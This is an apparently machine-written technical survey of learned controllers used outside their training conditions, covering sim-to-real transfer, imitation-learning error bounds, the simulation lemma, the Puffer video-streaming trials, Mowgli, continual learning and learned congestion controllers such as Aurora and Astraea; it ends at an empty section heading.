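# Learned controllers outside their training conditions: transfer from simulation, graph models, testing and monitoring

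## Learned controllers, simulators and distribution shift

A learned controller is a trained model that chooses actions for a system, or a trained predictor that a conventional controller relies on. Learned controllers pick the picture quality of streamed video, set the rate at which computers send data, steer drones and move robot hands. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in recent work it is usually a neural network. A controller runs in a closed loop, which means that each action changes the system and therefore the next observation.

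Engineers seldom train these models on the system that the models will control. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* that most training takes place in simulators because real data are scarce and a bad action can do serious damage. A simulator is software that computes how the system would respond. Some teams use an emulator, which runs real software under artificial conditions such as set delays and link speeds. Others build a testbed, a small installation of real hardware that stands in for the system in service.

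Speed is as important a reason as safety for training controllers in simulation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran 405 navigation trials with a small wheeled robot in a laboratory room, which took 40.5 hours. The same trials in a simulated copy of the room took under a minute. Each policy had been trained for 500 million simulated steps. A real trial lasted about six minutes and allowed at most 200 steps, so at that pace, training one policy on a single real robot would have taken more than 28 years.

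### Reinforcement learning and imitation

In reinforcement learning the controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward r after each one, and adjusts its policy to raise the expected return:

J(π) = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over chance events, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The method needs a reward that captures what the designer wants, and a system on which the controller can fail many thousands of times.

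Imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert, which may be a human driver or a planning program too slow for live use. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action from each observation, as an image classifier predicts a label from an image. It needs neither a reward nor trial and error. But the recordings cover only situations the expert encountered, so those of a good driver rarely show a car going off the road.

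### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's expected return in the simulator and on the real system. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) define it as an absolute value, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, and call it the performance gap. They reserve "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) uses "sim-to-real gap" more loosely, for any mismatch between a simulator's predictions and real observations. The distinction is useful because one controller may lose little performance despite a large difference between environments, while another may fail because of a small one.

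Aljalbout and colleagues trace the gap between simulation and reality to many sources. Observations differ because simulated depth cameras return clean images, while real ones lose data at the edges of objects. Dynamics, the way the state responds to an action, differ because simulators treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid, simplify contact and rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces motor torque. Actuation, the step from command to motion, also differs. Simulated motors mostly deliver the requested torque at once, whereas real ones have dead zones and slack in the gears, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter the command. Sensors, communication links and drive electronics add delay. The reward can also differ, since a simulator can score a robot on exact collision data that no real sensor supplies.

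All of these produce distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions of training and use. In an input shift, the controller receives observations that were rare or absent in training, such as images of a darker room, but the right response to each stays the same. In a dynamics shift, the same action has a different result, though the observations may look familiar. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a robot that reads the same state on snow and on dry ground but moves differently because of the friction. A runtime monitor, a component that checks for signs of failure, could not detect that change from a single reading. A shift of objective changes which outcomes count as good, and a structural shift changes the parts of the system, as when a power grid loses a line. A controller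 can also cause a shift without any outside change, when its own actions lead to situations absent from the training data. Engineers call any situation beyond the coverage of training out-of-distribution (OOD).

### A controller with one step of delay

Even a system whose state is a single number can produce a large gap. Let x(t) be the distance from a target at step t and u(t) the controller's correction, and suppose the simulator computes x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). The rule u(t) = −x(t) reduces the distance to zero in one step. No rule is faster, so a learning algorithm trained with this simulator would likely settle on it.

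Now suppose that measurements on the real system arrive one step late. The same rule then acts on x(t−1), so the system follows x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1). If the state has been resting at 1, it runs through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and repeats that cycle forever. When the state reaches zero, the controller is still correcting the previous error, so it pushes the system past the target.

With a gain of 0.5, the rule corrects half the measured error at each step, and the state settles with or without the delay. With the delay, the state runs 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0, shrinking to a quarter of its size every four steps. The lower gain makes the rule robust to the delay, but it also makes the response slower when there is no delay. The error then halves at each step and takes seven steps to fall below 1% of its starting value, whereas full correction took one.

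The table scores each rule with a reward of −|x| per step, added up over 60 steps without discounting.

| Gain | Return without delay | Return with delay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never acts) | −60 | −60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −2.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −1 | −40 | 39 |

The rule that scores best in the simulator has by far the widest gap, and the rule with no gap is useless because it never acts. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of transfer as minimising the gap, which, taken literally, would select the rule that never acts. An operator wants a high return on the real system, and the gap only measures how far to trust the simulator's estimate of that return. Training across both versions of this system, a small-scale form of domain randomisation, would favour the gain of 0.5, whose average return is about −2.2, compared with −20.5 for the full correction.

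### Errors that feed back

A controller's wrong action on one step changes the next observation, whereas a wrong weather forecast doesn't change the next day's weather. This makes control harder than prediction, even when the model's measured error rate is the same.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra cost a learner incurs compared with the expert it imitates. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step in situations the expert visits. If mistakes did not affect later observations, the extra cost would be about Tε. In a closed loop, a single mistake can lead to unfamiliar observations, on which the learner may go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can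 affect up to T steps, so the bound is T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra cost rises from 0.1 to as much as 10.

Some problems do reach that quadratic growth, but in many the growth is slower, especially where an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which runs the learner's current policy, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation, adds those answers to the data and trains again. After enough rounds, the extra cost can grow roughly in proportion to T. However, the method requires an expert who is available during training and a place where a half-trained policy can safely make mistakes, often a simulator.

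With continuous commands such as motor torques, the worst case is far more severe. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a learner's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system itself is stable, so that disturbances fade without help. The result covers every algorithm that learns from recordings alone and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and too little data for the learner to tell which pair it faces. Each expert stabilises its own system but not the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate either expert poorly, and any policy that imitates well enough destabilises one of the two systems. In the paper's simulations of a system of this kind,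 random commands kept it closer to the target in the long run than any of the learned policies did.

The same work found that diffusion policies, which draw actions from a generative model, performed better in the simulation. Action chunking, which commits to several actions at a time before observing again, improved them further. The work also found that recordings spread widely around the expert's usual path remove the exponential growth, even for plain behaviour cloning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines chunking and deliberately varied recordings as practical remedies. If the system is unstable and the recordings are narrow, no method that relies on those recordings alone avoids the worst case.

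### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma bounds the error in a simulator's estimate of the return when the simulator is slightly wrong at every step. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), for a model that an algorithm builds from its own experience. Lobel and Parr give the modern form in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

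The lemma assumes that the simulator and the real system have the same states, actions and discount factor, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. From every state and under every policy, the simulator's expected reward is off by at most δ, and it puts at most a share m of the next step's probability on the wrong states. (Lobel and Parr work with twice this quantity.) Then the returns of any one policy in the two environments differ by at most

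δ/(1 − γ) + γm/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, which is both the largest possible return and roughly the number of steps that matter. The formula multiplies an error in the reward by 100 but an error in the dynamics by 9,900, because a wrong state can lower the reward at every later step.

Lobel and Parr show that the classic bound is loose. Its proof adds a fresh error at each step without limit, as though more than the whole of the probability could go astray. They track instead the share on which the simulator and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − m)^t after t steps, and arrive at

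1/(1 − γ) − (1 − δ)/(1 − γ(1 − m))

No smaller bound holds under the same assumptions. A two-state example attains it exactly: in reality one state pays a reward of 1 for ever, while in the simulator the system leaks, with probability m per step, into a state that pays nothing. For γ = 0.99 and a perfect reward model, the two formulas give these ceilings on the error, out of a maximum return of 100:

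| Probability misplaced per step | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

So even if a simulator is 99% right at each step, the return it predicts can be off by half. The guarantee is weaker for a policy optimised in such a simulator, which Lobel and Parr show can fall short of the best policy for the real system by up to twice the bound. At an error of 1%, that is nearly the whole return.

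These are worst cases, and the assumptions fit physical systems poorly. The error must be at most m in every state, but a robot simulator may be accurate in free motion and poor at contact. A deterministic simulator that places a gripper one millimetre from its true position assigns all its probability to a wrong state, so m equals 1 and the lemma gives no guarantee, although the millimetre may be harmless. The lemma does not apply to the delay example, because the delayed system's next state depends on an older reading that x(t) does not contain. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the bound to simulators whose observations are approximate as well as their dynamics and rewards.

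### How optimisation exploits simulator errors

The lemma treats the simulator's errors as given. Training makes them worse in practice, because it searches for policies that score well, and a policy can score well by being good or by landing where the simulator errs in its favour. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the result the simulation optimisation bias. For a policy that training selects on n randomly drawn simulators, it is

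E[ max Ĵ(θ) ] − max E[ J(θ) ] ≥ 0

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, J is the return over the whole range of simulators and Ĵ the average over the n in the sample. The first term is the score that training reports, on average, and the second is the best score truly available.

Choosing the policy with the best simulated score tends to overestimate its value even when the simulator's errors average zero. If two policies are both worth 10 and the simulator independently misjudges each by +1 or −1 with equal chance, at least one gets +1 three times in four, so the winner's score averages 10.5. With ten such policies the average is 10.998, and reinforcement learning in effect compares enormous numbers of them. Muratore and colleagues show that drawing more simulators reduces the expected overestimate. Their proof assumes that the real system comes from the same range as the simulators,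 so it does not cover a flaw that every simulator shares.

Kadian and colleagues measured such a flaw by comparing nine navigation policies on the robot and in the scanned copy of the room, using settings close to those of a 2019 simulation contest. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. The simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, whereas the real robot stops when its bumper touches anything. The software also measured each slide as a straight line, even where that line passed through the wall, and the policies learned to exploit this shortcut during training.

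One camera-only policy scored 0.80 in the simulator with sliding on, using a measure that combines success with path length. It scored 0.64 with sliding off and 0.61 on the robot, so sliding accounts for most of the gap between simulator and robot. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world, but in their results this policy did better on the robot than two camera-only policies trained without sliding and with simulated motion noise, which scored 0.33 and 0.44. In this case, the exploit reduced the simulator's accuracy as a test more than it harmed the policy.

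The correlation for success rose to 0.844 with sliding off and the motion noise set to zero. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine policies in the same room, and this selection introduces its own optimisation bias.

Other work supports the broader point that a convincing simulator can rank policies wrongly. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between scores on a general simulated benchmark and scores on real robots, and 0.895 after the researchers rebuilt the simulation to match the real set-up. The comparison covers only four tasks. The policies had trained on real demonstrations, so they could not have learned to exploit the simulator, and the mismatch in test conditions is the likelier cause of the negative correlation.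 *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) studied robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. It found, on a single simulated task, that swapping the object changed the policies' scores but not their ranking, and concluded that the simulator's fidelity matters more than an exact match of objects.

### Graph neural networks

Many of the systems that need control are networks: routers joined by links, substations joined by power lines, robots in radio contact. An ordinary neural network with a fixed list of inputs, trained on 14 routers, has no place to put the data from a fifteenth. A graph neural network (GNN) removes that obstacle. It represents the system as a graph, with a node for each router or substation and an edge for each connection, and stores a short list of numbers h(v) for every node v. In one round of message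 passing, every node updates its numbers from those of its neighbours:

h′(v) = U( h(v), Σ M( h(v), h(w), e(v,w) ) )

The sum runs over all neighbours w of v, and e(v,w) holds the properties of the edge between them, such as the capacity of a link. M is a small learned network that computes a message, and U is another that combines the sum with what the node already stores.

The model applies the same M to every edge and the same U to every node, so the number of learned weights does not depend on the size of the graph, and the program runs unchanged on 15 routers or 1,500. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, renumbering the nodes changes only the order of the outputs. After k rounds, a node's numbers can depend on anything up to k edges away.

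A model that can run on larger graphs than it was trained on does not necessarily give correct answers there, which is what size generalisation requires. Suppose every node in the training graphs has exactly three neighbours, and the right answer for a node is the total traffic its neighbours send. One set of weights might add up the traffic, while another might return three times the average. Both give the same results on every training graph, so the training data can't show which is right. At a node with ten neighbours that send one unit each, the first returns the correct answer, 10, and the second returns 3.

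A graph model can also fail because a node is too far from a change to receive information about it. In a small training graph, three rounds of message passing may be enough for information about a broken link to reach every node. In a larger graph, after the same three rounds, a node six edges from the break computes the same answer as it did before the link failed.

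## Video streaming: controllers trained on recorded networks meet real viewers

A streaming service cuts each programme into chunks a few seconds long and compresses every chunk at several levels, from small and blurry to large and sharp. The viewer's player stores chunks in a buffer, which drains at one second of video per second during playback. If the buffer runs empty before the next chunk arrives, playback stalls. An adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm chooses which version of each chunk to send without knowing how fast the connection will be during the download. These choices form a closed loop, because a chunk that takes too long to arrive leaves less video in the buffer for the next decision.

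Designers of ABR algorithms had claimed gains of 3% to 25% over earlier methods, based on recorded connections or real-world tests lasting hours or days. To check such claims on real viewers, a group at Stanford built Puffer, a free website that streams live American television and randomly assigns each visit to one of several algorithms. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports the main trial.

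### The competing algorithms

Buffer-based control (BBA) uses a fixed formula, without any predictions, to convert the buffer level into a maximum chunk size. It then sends the best-looking version of the chunk under that limit.

Model-predictive control (MPC) estimates the connection's speed, works out how the buffer would change under different sequences of upcoming chunks, sends the first chunk of the best sequence and then repeats the process. The version on Puffer, MPC-HM, estimates speed by the harmonic mean of the last five measurements, which gives more weight to the slow ones. Neither MPC-HM nor RobustMPC-HM, a more cautious variant, contains a trained model.

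In Pensieve, a neural network makes the whole decision. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays recorded connection speeds, with a reward for high bitrate (bits per second of video), few stalls and few changes of bitrate.

Fugu, the Stanford group's own design, keeps the MPC planner and replaces only the speed estimate, using a neural network that predicts how long a proposed chunk will take to arrive. The network was trained in situ, meaning on data recorded in the deployment where it runs. Ordinary supervised learning was enough because the log contains the true transmission time of every chunk that Puffer sent. Training a policy like Pensieve is harder because it requires the outcomes of choices that were never made, which usually takes a simulator or live experiments.

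### Why Fugu predicts a distribution

Fugu's planner gives each chunk K a quality-of-experience score:

QoE = Q(K) − λ·|Q(K) − Q(K′)| − μ·max( T(K) − B, 0 )

Q(K) is the picture quality, K′ is the previous chunk, T(K) is the transmission time and B is the seconds of video in the buffer. Puffer measures quality in decibels (dB) using SSIM, an index that compares the compressed picture with the original. The group set λ to 1 and μ to 100. Average quality on Puffer was about 16.6 dB, so a one-second stall subtracts about as much from the score as the quality of six average chunks adds. Fugu maximises the expected total score over the next five chunks, roughly ten seconds of video.

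The only unknown in the planner's score for a chunk is its transmission time, T(K). The network gives a probability for each of 21 ranges of transmission time, from under a quarter of a second to over 9.75 seconds. Suppose the buffer holds three seconds of video, and a sharp version of the next chunk, with a quality of 17 dB, has a 90% chance of arriving in one second and a 10% chance of taking five. A blurrier version, at 15 dB, will certainly arrive in time. A planner that used only the most likely time for the sharp version (one second) or the average (1.4 seconds) would predict no stall and send it. A planner that uses the full distribution accounts for the 10% chance of a two-second stall, which lowers the sharp version's expected score by 20 points. Ignoring the penalty for changes in quality, the sharp version then scores −3 and the blurrier one 15.

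Yan and colleagues tested this on live viewers by running a version of Fugu that used only the middle of the most likely range. Video stalled for five times as large a share of viewing time as with full Fugu, with no significant gain in picture quality. Replacing the neural network with a linear model made video stall 2.5 times as much as with full Fugu. The network's predictions also depended on the size of the proposed chunk and on the server's own measurements of the connection, such as the round-trip time. Chunk size mattered because a chunk twice as large does not take exactly twice as long to send.

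### The randomised trial

Puffer's viewers did not know which algorithm they had, and they kept the same one when they changed channels. The group recruited them through advertisements, press coverage and paid online workers. The server held ten versions of every two-second chunk, and the buffer held at most 15 seconds of video. The main trial ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 637,189 streams to 54,612 internet addresses, for a total of 13.1 stream-years (years of video on one screen).

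| Algorithm | Share of time stalled (%) | Average visit (minutes) | Picture quality (SSIM, dB) | Change in quality between chunks (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12 | 31.0 | 16.01 | 0.98 |
| Fugu | 0.13 | 33.6 | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| Pensieve | 0.17 | 31.6 | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| BBA | 0.19 | 32.1 | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| MPC-HM | 0.22 | 30.8 | 16.61 | 0.79 |

Only Fugu consistently beat the simple buffer rule on both stalls and picture quality. RobustMPC-HM stalled about as little as Fugu but had the lowest picture quality of the five. Fugu and MPC-HM share a planner and an objective, so comparing them best shows the effect of the learned part. Replacing a five-sample average with the trained predictor cut the time stalled by about 40%.

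Viewers with Fugu also stayed 5–9% longer, but the whole difference came from sessions of more than three hours, and the researchers could not explain it. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019), the preprint on a shorter run of the same trial, had reported a difference of 10–20% from 458,801 streams. Between the two versions, the researchers added data and corrected errors in their analysis software.

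### How much video a comparison needs

Stalls are rare and occur mostly on slow connections. Only 4% of streams had any, and slow connections accounted for 83% of stalls but only 14% of viewing time. Fugu's share of the trial was about 2.6 stream-years, of which 0.13%, or about 30 hours, was stalled, so a few bad connections can noticeably change the total. Even with at least 2.5 stream-years for each algorithm, the 95% confidence intervals on stall rates ranged from ±13% to ±21% of the measured value. With one stream-year each, the trial could not have detected a 20% improvement. Many of the gains claimed in earlier work were smaller than 20%, and some were based on real-world tests of only a few days.

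The noise also makes it hard to train a policy on live viewers. Reinforcement learning depends on detecting small changes in reward, but Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two stream-years of data to distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. If the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, a 1% difference would take about 450 stream-years. Puffer, which averages 60 viewers at a time, would need seven and a half years to collect that much. YouTube, which the group understood to have more than 60 million streams running at once, would need about four minutes. Yet even with 30 million streams, a Facebook test of an algorithm similar to Pensieve found no change in stalls beyond the noise.

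### Training in emulation and training in situ

Pensieve's poor result against BBA is weak evidence that simulator training fails, because the two algorithms differed in more than their training. Pensieve maximised bitrate, but the trial measured picture quality. On bitrate, Pensieve came second to BBA. Unlike Pensieve, the other four algorithms received the SSIM of every version of each upcoming chunk. Most of Pensieve's original evaluation used a single test video, but Puffer needed the version of Pensieve that handles many videos, which had been tested less thoroughly. The group did ask Pensieve's designers for advice, and it trained six models and deployed the best.

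One possible cause was that Pensieve had been trained on recorded connections unlike Puffer's. To test this, the group retrained it on speeds recorded from randomly chosen Puffer sessions and ran the new version in a month-long comparison of 244,028 streams. It did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. More representative recordings therefore did not close the gap, though Pensieve's reward still differed from the trial's measure of quality.

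A second version of Fugu gives a cleaner comparison because it had the same planner, objective and type of predictor, but its predictor was trained in an emulator. The emulator ran Puffer's real server and browsers over artificial links whose capacity followed broadband recordings from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Every link had the same 40-millisecond delay, and every client played the same ten-minute clip. In a comparison of 44,326 streams to real viewers in early 2019, this version did worse than every other algorithm, and Yan and colleagues call its performance "horrible". The predictor had no reward to maximise, so it could not have learned to exploit the emulator's errors as a reinforcement learner might.

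The result shows that the source of the data mattered, but not which difference hurt performance. The FCC recordings had a different spread of speeds from Puffer's connections. The emulator also left out effects that recordings of speed don't capture, such as changing delay, competing traffic and the way speed depends on chunk size. In-situ training removes all of these differences at once. However, all its data came from one university server sending to viewers in one country, and the group could not say whether the trained model would work from another server.

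### A simulator-trained policy that worked

A later result from the same website suggests that policies trained in simulation can work well with real viewers. In *Plume*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a policy called Gelato by reinforcement learning on replayed connections and ran it on Puffer for more than a year. They report that Gelato was the first algorithm on the site to improve both video quality and stalling by a statistically significant margin, and that it stalled 78% less than Fugu and 75% less than the previous best controller, which came from the CausalSim project.

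Their explanation is that earlier training included too few difficult connections. Fewer than 6.5% of the Puffer recordings from two months of 2021 had an average speed below the average bitrate of the best-quality video. A policy trained on a random sample therefore gets little practice at the decisions that lead to stalls. Plume computes statistical features of each recording, clusters similar recordings, and samples the important clusters more often for training.

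Even a crude version of the idea helped in simulation. Patel and colleagues divided the recordings into fast and slow and drew equally from both, which improved results on the slow recordings without lowering the overall score. A standard alternative, which replays the steps the learner predicted worst, made no significant difference. This method reuses past experience but does not give the policy more chances to act on a slow connection.

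This may explain why Pensieve gained so little from random Puffer recordings. But Gelato is also a different controller, so the live result does not isolate the effect of the sampling.

### Mowgli: learning from an existing controller's logs

Video calls are harder to control because the sender compresses the picture live and adjusts the target bitrate about every 50 milliseconds. Many services use Google Congestion Control (GCC), a set of hand-written rules. In *Mowgli*, Agarwal, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested a reinforcement learner that trained during live calls. On their testbed, 62% of the calls made during training had a lower bitrate than under GCC and 43% had more freezing, even though the learner handed control back to GCC when it detected overuse of the connection.

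Mowgli learns a policy from GCC's logs alone, without a simulator or experiments on callers. Imitating the logs would only reproduce GCC, so Mowgli has to improve on them. Agarwal and colleagues observed that GCC tends to make the right adjustment too late. In one recording, it took three seconds to slow down after capacity fell, and in another, it took 40 seconds to use capacity that had returned. The logs therefore contain good actions taken at the wrong time. An idealised program that was given the true capacity in advance, but could use only the actions in each log, raised bitrates by 19% and cut freezes by 80%.

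The danger is that nobody has tried the new combinations of situation and action. Mowgli trains a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward of taking action a in situation s, and a policy that picks the actions the critic rates highest. If the critic overrates an action that never appears in the logs, the policy will choose it. Mowgli therefore adds a penalty to the critic's training loss:

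α · ( average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the logged actions )

Minimising this penalty term lowers the estimates for actions the policy favours and raises those for actions GCC took, so the policy departs from GCC only where the logs support the change. The weight α controls how cautious the policy is. The critic also predicts a distribution of outcomes, because the same action can turn out well or badly as the network changes. Without the penalty, the freeze rate at the 90th percentile of calls was 11.3 times higher, and without the distribution it was 9.9 times higher.

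In emulation, Mowgli raised bitrates by about 15–39% over GCC and cut freeze rates by 60–100%, depending on the percentile. It nearly matched a policy trained by live trial and error. But the researchers had no access to a commercial service, so they made the "production logs" by running GCC in the same emulator they used for testing. Mowgli therefore faced no gap between simulation and reality in these tests.

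The more relevant trial tested Mowgli on real mobile networks, after training it on just over eight hours of GCC calls in Princeton and San Jose. Mowgli achieved higher bitrates than GCC in those cities, and bitrates 2–21% higher than GCC in New York and Nashville, where it had no training data. The trial found no statistically detectable difference in freezes with 120 runs per algorithm in each setting. Freezes are rare, so differences in them are hard to detect, as they were in Puffer.

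Mowgli learns its policies from logs, and they can perform badly on networks unlike those in the logs. A policy trained on logs from 4G and 5G connections and tested on wired and 3G ones had a median bitrate 45.8% lower than a policy trained for those networks. Its freeze rate at the 75th percentile was 40 times higher, or about 31% of the call instead of 0.77%. A policy trained on wired and 3G logs and tested on 4G and 5G connections lost only 1.8% in median bitrate. GCC had run at much higher bitrates on the 4G and 5G connections, which may explain why a policy trained there did so badly on slower ones. A single policy trained on both sets of logs performed nearly as well on wired and 3G networks as the policy trained only for them.

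### Whether a deployed model should keep learning

The Puffer group retrained Fugu's predictor every day on the previous two weeks of data because they expected an older model to become less accurate. In August 2019, they compared it with frozen versions from February, March, April and May. The February version did not differ detectably from the one retrained daily. However, the test had only 106 to 131 stream-days per version, according to the 2019 preprint, and by the square-root rule above that was too few to detect a difference in stalls of less than about 35%. The group resumed the comparison in October and by January 2020 had 10.7 stream-years across the five versions, enough to detect a difference of about 15%. They still found no benefit from daily retraining.

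Later data support this finding. Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024), in *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, examined almost 900 days of Puffer records and found that daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and reduced stalled time by 4.17% on average, compared with the frozen February 2019 model. The effect on stalling varied widely. In some months the retrained model stalled half as much as the frozen one, and in others twice as much.

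Dietmüller and colleagues blame the random choice of training data, which fills the sample with ordinary connections. Patel and colleagues make a similar argument for reinforcement learning. Dietmüller and colleagues' system, Memento, keeps a fixed store of a million examples. It estimates how many similar examples surround each batch and is more likely to discard batches from crowded regions. It retrains only when the store has gained enough new kinds of examples. Over 292 days from October 2022, with about 10.8 stream-years of video, Fugu with Memento spent 0.20% of the time stalled, against 0.24% for the frozen model, a reduction that Dietmüller and colleagues put at 14%. Picture quality was almost unchanged. Memento retrained seven times, four of them in the first eight days. A variant that always discarded from the most crowded region kept accumulating rare examples, including noise,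 and lost 4.4% in picture quality.

The frozen February model was by then more than three years old and still usable. One likely reason is that Fugu's predictor takes as input the transmission times of the last eight chunks and current measurements of the connection. It can respond to a slow network without any change to its weights, provided it has learned how such networks behave.

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) makes the opposite case. It argues that the best controller never stops learning if the system is too complex for any achievable policy to be optimal and a reward signal is still available after release. Distribution shift, including shift caused by the controller's own actions, makes a frozen policy perform worse until somebody notices and retrains it.

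Behdin and colleagues' main examples are commercial. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from them in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers learns from completed matches, and the company credits it with over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Behdin and colleagues cite no comparison with a frozen copy of the same model for either company, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from continual learning and how much from a better model.

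Puffer ran that comparison, but with a supervised predictor rather than a reinforcement-learning policy. Behdin and colleagues advise operators to ask whether feedback continues after release, whether performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. Fugu kept receiving feedback after release, but its performance did not measurably fall during the first year. Puffer also collects far less feedback than Cursor, and because stalls are rare, a learner that updates on a few weeks of them may be fitting noise.

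Behdin and colleagues point out that a fixed policy can become unsafe as conditions change, in answer to the objection that it is safer because engineers can test it fully before release. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. In Mowgli's calls, live learning still did harm despite a fallback, although that learner started from nothing and a pre-trained one should do less. Behdin and colleagues also accept that retraining can count as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain, as Memento does. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often to update. An operator can test this by keeping a frozen copy of the controller in the random assignment, as Puffer did.

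## Congestion control: learned rules outside their training range

The algorithms on Puffer choose which version of a video chunk to send, and a separate program on the sending computer, the congestion controller, sets how fast to send it. The controller's only information about the path comes from the receiver's acknowledgements, which show how long packets take and how many go missing. They don't directly show how much capacity the path has or how many other senders are using it.

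The round-trip time (RTT) is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. A path carries data no faster than its slowest link, the bottleneck. When packets arrive faster than the bottleneck can send them, they wait in its buffer, which lengthens the RTT. Once the buffer is full, the router discards any more that arrive. The base RTT is the RTT when no packets are waiting.

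Most controllers set a congestion window, the amount of unacknowledged data allowed in flight. The sender delivers about one window per RTT, so the smallest window that keeps the bottleneck busy is the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the bandwidth multiplied by the base RTT. At 100 megabits per second (Mbps) and 40 milliseconds, the BDP is 500 kilobytes, or about 333 full-sized packets. A larger window doesn't increase throughput, because the extra packets wait in the buffer. On this path, a full buffer adds 40 milliseconds of delay if it holds one BDP and 160 milliseconds if it holds four.

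People designed the congestion control rules Cubic and BBR. Cubic, the default in Linux, ignores delay and enlarges the window until a packet is lost, then cuts it. BBR estimates the bottleneck's bandwidth and the base RTT and sends at the estimated rate.

### Four learned controllers

Aurora was among the first congestion controllers to use deep reinforcement learning. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained it in a simulator of a few hundred lines of code, on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps. In emulation, it used nearly all the capacity of links as fast as 128 Mbps. This is partly because its inputs are mostly ratios, such as the current delay divided by the lowest delay so far, which have similar values on fast and slow links. Aurora did poorly at a delay of 1 millisecond, well below the 50-millisecond minimum in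 its training. Jay and colleagues attribute this to the emulator's packet processing, which adds about a millisecond of noise that the simulator lacked.

The simulator also had only one sender, so Aurora never shared a link during training. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran several Aurora flows (a flow is one stream of packets from a sender to a receiver) over an 80 Mbps link, and one flow left the others with no bandwidth.

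Orca keeps a conventional algorithm. Cubic changes the window at every acknowledgement, and a neural network adjusts the result at regular intervals, by default every 20 milliseconds. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, give its reward as

R = (T − λL) / B_max × D

where T is throughput, L is the loss rate, λ sets the penalty for loss and B_max is the maximum bandwidth. The factor D is 1 while the RTT stays within a set multiple of the lowest RTT observed, and shrinks as the RTT rises above that. Nothing in the formula rewards sharing, so any fairness has to come from Cubic.

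Sage, like Mowgli, learned from logs. In *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023) ran 13 conventional algorithms from Linux in more than 1,000 emulated networks and recorded over 60 million data points. A flow was rewarded for high throughput and low delay in networks where it ran alone, and for taking its fair share in networks where it competed with Cubic. The trained neural network sets the congestion window itself, and conventional code handles only general functions such as opening a connection.

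Astraea's learned policy also has full control of the congestion window. Liao and colleagues trained it in an emulator with two to five flows at a time, all running the same policy, and with a reward that fell when their throughputs differed. The links ran at 40 to 160 Mbps with base RTTs of 10 to 140 milliseconds. The policy tolerates more delay when a flow has little bandwidth. Flows that share a queue have the same queueing delay, so a slower flow keeps growing at a delay that makes a faster one shrink, until their throughputs are equal. Training rewarded this behaviour only under the conditions listed above.

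### Fairness inside and outside the training range

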